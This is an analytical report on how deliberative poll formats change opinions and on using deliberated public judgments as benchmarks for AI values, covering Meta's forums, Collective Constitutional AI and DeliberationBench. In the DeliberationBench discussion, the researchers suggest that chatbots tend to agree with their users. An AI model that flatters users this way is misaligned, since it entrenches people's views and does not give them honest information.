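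The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot show cause and effect. If reading the materials had already persuaded a group to support a wealth tax, its members would speak in favour of the tax and then report a more favourable opinion, even if the conversation changed nobody's mind. Members who only listened could also report a more favourable opinion, because they had access to the same materials.

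Even judging whether a statement supports a proposal was difficult. Four graduate students all agreed on only 15 of 40 statements, though the model matched their consensus at least as well as a single student did. "Justification" again means examples and anecdotes. Westwood's result suggests that people who argue like Dev are more persuasive, while this one suggests the same of people who argue like Anna. Together, the results suggest that supporting a view in some way goes with more persuasion, but not that logical argument in particular does.

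### Large changes of opinion in poor discussions

The Geneva experiment on political rights for foreigners, by Baccaro and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that the format that changes the most minds also has the best discussions. In March 2012, 122 students talked in 12 groups for about 75 minutes. All the groups met in person, so the experiment compares ways of running a discussion within one format. The researchers provided no briefing materials or experts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change or effect.

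| | No position at the outset | Position at the outset | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross opinion change (0–10 scale) | 1.8* | 1.0* | 1.2* |
| Net opinion change | −1.4* | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Change in knowledge score | +0.02 | +0.07* | +0.08* |
| Contributions with relevant points | 81% | 91% | 81% |
| Contributions with no substance | 16% | 7% | 15% |
| Extra opinion change for each point of support among the rest of the group | +1.1* | +0.2 | +0.5 |

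When nobody had to take a position at the start, the same student could have become more or less favourable to foreigners' rights depending on which table they joined. Baccaro and colleagues interpret this as a sign of pressure to conform.

Knowledge scores improved significantly under two of the three procedures, but the differences between the procedures were not significant. Learning also did not closely follow the quality of discussion. Groups that reflected first had the largest measured gain in knowledge, although they made no more relevant points than groups that took no position. The experiment had only four groups per procedure, so it is better evidence that large changes can accompany poor discussion than that good discussion prevents them.

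The amount of opinion change therefore cannot by itself show which format is better. People may change their minds because they heard a good argument, or because most of their group disagreed with them. Checking whether changes depend on the group's starting views helps distinguish the two. In the two foreign policy polls of 2003, changes depended little on those views either in person or online, which counts against one form of conformity as the reason for the larger shifts in Philadelphia. In Finland, opinions also moved furthest in the hotel. The average shift does not show whether people there were responding to better arguments, which would favour meeting in person, or following the group, which would count against it.

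## Deliberated judgments as a reference for AI values

Some AI developers now use deliberation to ask the public how their models should behave. In October 2023, Meta held a forum on chatbots by live video with an automated moderator. In the Finnish trial, this format changed opinions least overall. Other researchers have since used the forum's results to build a benchmark for language models. If the format changes participants' answers, it also changes the standard used to judge the models.

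### Public deliberations about AI

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Community Forum (unrelated to the American healthcare trial of the same name), in which 1,545 people considered 38 proposals over one weekend, such as whether a chatbot may use someone's past conversations without telling them. The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Another 1,108 people served as controls. Participants received briefing materials vetted by an advisory committee, discussed the arguments in small groups on the Stanford platform and put questions to experts.

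Participants learned something, but many still did not know the basics. The briefing materials answered all five knowledge questions, yet the average share of correct answers among Americans rose only from 41 to 50 percent. By the end, half of them knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, and 37 percent could identify an accurate description of how chatbots work. Giving participants balanced information therefore does not guarantee that they will base their judgments on it.

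A simple before-and-after comparison also exaggerates how much the event changed opinions. American participants' average answers changed significantly on 16 of 36 items, but they changed significantly more than the controls' answers on only four. For example, participants' support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The controls' support also fell, by 0.37 points, so about 0.6 points of the drop can be attributed to the forum. The comparison with controls is less precise, so some of the other 12 changes may also be partly due to the event.

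After deliberating with the same materials, Germans and Spaniards moved in opposite directions on whether chatbots should be human-like. The German average fell from 5.2 to 4.8, while the Spanish average rose from 4.8 to 5.6, so both crossed the midpoint of the scale. Both changes were statistically significant, although the report gives no control comparison for this question. Anyone who uses such a result as a reference judgment has to state which population deliberated, as well as the format.

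Stanford has run several deliberations about AI since then:

| Date | Where | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Nearly 900 | How proactive, personal and human-like AI agents should be |
| October 2025 | United States, with a separate group in Colorado | 202 and 52 | Proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions |
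| November 2025 | India and United States | 503 | How people should use AI agents, and where agents are most valuable |

The 2024 forum surveyed participants before and after and compared them with 1,033 controls, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). The Colorado proposals in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* deal with software that makes decisions about people, not with chatbots. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash as partners in the November event.

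It is harder to tell what the companies did with the answers. Broxmeyer (2024) writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta published the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* notes that, after the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it acts on the results. A company can use a forum's results to write product rules without scoring a model against those results.

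In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used a written format for Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on principles drawn from the statements with broad support. Participants did not reply to one another or complete a survey before and after a discussion, so the exercise collected public preferences but was not a deliberation in the sense used here. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, funded ten teams to test different methods, so its results do not represent any single format.

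A direct test of format would randomly assign people to two formats and ask both groups the same questions about AI. Meta's 2023 forum used only one format. According to CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, CIP joined the industry-wide forum and announced a round of its own Global Dialogues on AI agents, which made a rougher comparison possible. Asking identical questions in both projects would show whether the answers differ, though the participants would differ too.

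### Benchmarks built on deliberative polls

Two unrelated projects are called *DeliberationBench*. Kaushal and Singh (2026) test whether language models give better answers after deliberating with one another, and use no public opinion data. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls to judge how chatbots influence people.

Hewitt and colleagues reason that people who disagree about politics may still agree that a balanced deliberation is a legitimate way to change minds. They therefore consider a chatbot's influence less worrying if it shifts opinions much as a deliberation does. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of six models and one of 12 topics. Three quarters discussed the topic with the chatbot, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

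The proposals came from four American deliberative polls. The paper reports 65 proposals, but its list by topic adds up to 63: 34 from Meta's chatbot forum, 12 from the 2021 climate poll, eight from a poll on democratic reform and nine from America in One Room in 2019. The Meta and climate polls used automated video, while the 2019 poll took place in person. The benchmark therefore combines formats, and a model could match deliberated judgments better on one topic than on another because the formats differed.

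Across proposals, the average shifts after talking to a chatbot were positively associated with the shifts in the polls, for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The people who had talked about travel showed no such association. The six models did not differ significantly in their effects. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but researchers can repeat the method.

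A positive association is a weak form of agreement. Suppose deliberation shifts opinion on three proposals by +1.0, +0.5 and −0.5 points, and a chatbot shifts it by +0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. The two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot's are much smaller, and its shift on the third proposal is in the opposite direction. So a positive association doesn't guarantee that the chatbot meets even the weakest standard, shifting opinion in the same direction as deliberation, on any particular proposal.

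Random error also affects the reference itself. On most of the chatbot items, the American forum had no clear effect beyond the change among controls, so part of what the benchmark treats as the effect of deliberation may be random error or a reaction to the news. Hewitt and colleagues point out that such noise weakens the measured association, so the true agreement may be closer. But anyone using the benchmark to criticise a model on a single proposal would need to check that the forum had changed opinion on it.

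The chatbot half of the benchmark also comes close to testing the same AI items in two settings, since Americans considered them both in video groups and in private text conversations with a model. Opinions shifted in related ways in the two settings, but disagreement changed differently. The standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was not significantly larger than among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07). On the political questions, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together in the polls but not after talking to a chatbot. One explanation the researchers suggest is that chatbots tend to agree with their users, while people with opposing views do not. The two samples were also recruited separately and about two years apart, so this comparison has the same problems as one between separately run polls.

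In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) instead ask whether a model can imitate how people change their minds. They gave models the characteristics of 526 participants in America in One Room, such as age, party and income. Each simulated participant answered questions, read a balanced briefing and answered again without seeing its first answers. The table shows the average change on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they think clearly. A positive number means more hostility.

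| | Change on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

None of the models matched the people. Wali and Tayyab say that both received the same briefing, but the people also spent a weekend talking to one another in person and questioning experts, while the models only read it. People who read the briefing alone would be a better human reference for the benchmark.

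GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile when the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, so the models' changes also depend on something other than the arguments. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the policy content triggers the models' different errors. The irrelevant text could also serve as a control condition. Subtracting its effect reduces Gemini's change from −1.4 to about −0.6, still roughly three times the human change, and makes GPT-5.1's error larger.

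### An item whose label depends on the format

Both benchmarks measure change. A simpler benchmark would check whether a model's stance on a proposal matches the public's considered view. A researcher would have to turn several hundred ratings into one label, most obviously "for" if the average is above the midpoint and "against" if it is below.

The Finnish proposal to abolish the diesel tax shows what can go wrong. The table uses the final averages from Jäske's slides, which give no measure of spread. The intervals are therefore based on an assumed standard deviation of three points for final answers, with groups of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.05.

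| Format | Final average | Approximate 95% interval | Label from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated moderator, online | 5.5 | 5.0 to 6.0 | For |
| Human moderator, online | 5.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 | None |
| Human moderator, in person | 4.2 | 3.7 to 4.7 | Against |

A model's answer in favor of abolishing the tax would be right by the automated groups' judgment but wrong by the hotel groups'. The groups' starting opinions differed by only 0.2 points, so that difference explains little of the final 1.3-point gap.

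More participants would not solve the problem, because an ordinary interval shows how much the result might vary with different participants, not with a different format. On these assumptions, a researcher who had only the automated groups would be about 98 percent confident that the true average was above 5. That confidence would be justified for deliberation in the automated format, but not for deliberation at the hotel.

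A rough correction is to count format as another source of uncertainty. Once sampling error has been removed, the three averages still vary between formats with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. For the automated groups this gives:

combined standard error = √(0.24² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.65

The interval around 5.5 then widens to about 4.2 to 6.8, and the result is no longer labeled "for". One question and three formats are too few to estimate this variation well, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

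On the other three Finnish items, no two formats ended on opposite sides of the midpoint. All three formats ended above it on drug consumption rooms and on the fuel price, although the fuel averages ranged from 5.2 to 7.1. On cannabis, the in-person and automated averages were above 5 and the Zoom average was exactly 5. A benchmark that recorded only "for" or "against" would therefore have hidden the largest difference between formats, on the fuel price, and made a smaller one, on diesel, look like a complete reversal.

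### An average is not a majority

Even if the formats agreed on the average, it would not show what most people thought. The following invented groups of 100 people have the same averages as the automated and in-person groups in Finland:

| Answers | Average | Share above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people at 10, 50 at 3, 10 at 0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 55 people at 7, 35 at 1, 10 at 0 | 4.2 | 55% |

In both groups the majority is on the opposite side from the average, because the minority feels more strongly. The published averages cannot rule out something similar in Finland.

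This happened on a smaller scale in Meta's forum. After deliberation, Americans averaged 4.91 on whether chatbots should be human-like, just on the "no" side. Yet more were in favour (43.4 percent) than against (39.0 percent), with 11.5 percent in the middle and 6.1 percent unsure. This 4.4-point lead has a margin of error of about nine points, even before allowing for groups and weighting, so the sample does not show which side was larger.

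Using the whole distribution as the label avoids having to choose. One measure of how far a model is from the public is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

distance = ½ × Σ |model's share − public's share|

A distance of 0 means that the shares are identical, and 100 percent means that they do not overlap at all. Suppose each model answers the question about human-like chatbots many times:

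| Model | Score if the average sets the label | Score if the larger side sets the label | Distance from the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in favour | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Always against | 100% | 0% | 61% |
| 45% in favour, 10% middle, 40% against, 5% unsure | 40% | 45% | 3% |

With a single label, which of the first two models scores as perfect and which as useless depends on how the researcher summarises the same answers. Using the distribution puts both almost equally far from the public, which is a fairer description because each model fails to reflect about half the population.

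The third model does best on distance, though it may only be picking answers at random. That is acceptable in a model meant to simulate the public, but a chatbot that advises people should not randomly give opposite answers to the same question. Researchers therefore need another way to score chatbots on questions that divide people. They could give credit for describing the disagreement accurately, or leave those questions out.

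### How good a cheaper format has to be

One argument for automated video is that it preserves features of deliberation that an ordinary survey lacks. Meta's participants had balanced information, heard reasons from people who disagreed and could question experts. In Finland, opinion moved in the same direction as it did in person on every topic. The lower cost also makes it easier to include more people and countries. Without the cheaper format, the realistic reference for AI values would often be an ordinary poll or the views of the developer's own staff, rather than in-person deliberation.

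However, opinions in the automated groups in Finland moved only about half as far as in the in-person groups. A larger shift is not necessarily better. In the Geneva experiment, opinions moved most where the discussion was poor and people followed their group. This is a good reason not to treat in-person judgments as the true answer. But when the two formats produce different labels, neither label is a reliable reference, because nobody has shown which format is right.

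Smaller shifts do little harm when opinion is lopsided. Seventy-one percent of the Americans in Meta's forum opposed making chatbots as human-like as possible without telling the user, and the average rating was 2.8 on a 0-to-10 scale. Adding 1.9 points, the largest gap between final averages in Finland (on the fuel price), would still leave that rating below the midpoint. But only six of the 36 American averages on that scale were at least two points from the midpoint, and 14 were within one point of it. Most of the clear labels concern consent, safety and control, but developers need more guidance on the contested questions about personality and offensive jokes.

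Another objection is that the exchange of reasons is weaker, as the Finnish participants' ratings suggest. For a benchmark that uses only the final ratings, this matters only if better reasons would have changed those ratings. It matters much more if a developer wants to know why people oppose something, so that a model can apply the principle behind their opposition to new cases. Chang and colleagues left the participants' arguments for later reports, and a developer cannot tell from the ratings alone whether people disliked secret use of their data because of privacy, manipulation or the lack of a choice.

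Selection may be the most serious problem for questions about AI. In the United States, YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 were interested in the forum and 393 took part. Before deliberation, participants and controls gave similar answers on almost every proposal. Chang and colleagues treat this as evidence that participants' attitudes were representative. However, the controls had also said they were interested in joining, so the comparison cannot show whether interested people differ from everyone else.

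Weighting by age, gender, race and education may not remove such a difference. American chatbot users were about 20 percentage points more favourable to human-like chatbots than non-users. If a format raised the proportion of users in the sample from 40 to 60 percent, the share in favour would rise by four points, about the size of the lead in Meta's forum. Organisers could also weight by chatbot use, but they would have to measure it beforehand, because the share of American participants who had tried ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60 to 71 percent between the two surveys.

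In-person events also select who takes part, perhaps more strongly, because fewer people can spare a weekend away. A cheaper online format could therefore represent the public better even if its discussions were worse. Randomly assigning participants to formats removes this possible advantage from the comparison, so choosing fairly between formats for reference judgments also requires evidence on who accepts an invitation to each.

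The trials also compared formats on fuel taxes, drugs, healthcare and guns, while tests of AI values often use moral scenarios, such as whether an assistant should keep a user's secret from a relative. Facts may matter less in such scenarios, so format might have less effect if it works through learning. Hearing from someone who has been in that position may matter more, which could favour meeting in person. Opinions on the hospital dilemma in the American healthcare trial hardly changed in any format, so that trial doesn't settle how much format matters for moral scenarios. Meta's items on disclosure and consent are closer to such scenarios, but they cover general rules, and people who agree on a rule can still disagree about a case.

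Voting on written statements is further from deliberation than any live format. It works well for finding principles that many people already support, and it lets participants raise issues that the organisers missed. But agreement in such a vote is weak evidence that the same people would still agree after hearing the strongest objection. Benchmark developers who use these votes should therefore describe them as preferences, not considered judgments.

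### Matching the standard to the use

How closely two formats must agree depends on what the benchmark measures.

| Use of the benchmark | What the formats must share |
|---|---|
| Checking whether a chatbot pushes users the way deliberation does | Direction of change, on each item |
| Testing whether a model can predict how far people will move | Size of change |
| Marking a model's answer as for or against the public's view | Share of people on each side after deliberation |
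| Testing whether a model represents the range of views | Final distribution of opinion |
| Deriving principles that a model will apply to new cases | Reasons for the judgment, as well as the final distribution |

Marking a for-or-against answer requires part of the third standard, the same final distribution, even though it needs only one word per item. Near the midpoint, a small error can reverse the result.

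The evidence supports using automated video for the first row more than for the others, because opinions shifted in the same direction across the Finnish formats. Even there, a researcher should drop items on which deliberators moved no more than controls. Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match the polls. A model could produce the same shifts by different means, and a chatbot might sometimes have better information than the participants. They left out topics such as immigration because circumstances had changed since the poll. Questions about AI may go out of date even faster, since Americans gave their views on chatbots in 2023, before most had any experience of AI agents.

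For the other uses, a developer could test the cheaper format on a sample of the benchmark's own items. Suppose the equivalence margin is one point, individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the formats have the same effect. An 80 percent chance of showing equivalence on an item would then require about 107 people per format if everyone is independent. With groups of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, it would require about 155 per format, or about 310 for an in-person and an automated arm together, which is fewer than the 393 Americans who took part in Meta's forum. A one-point margin would still be too wide for the 14 items whose averages were within a point of the midpoint, so those items should keep their full distributions or have no label.
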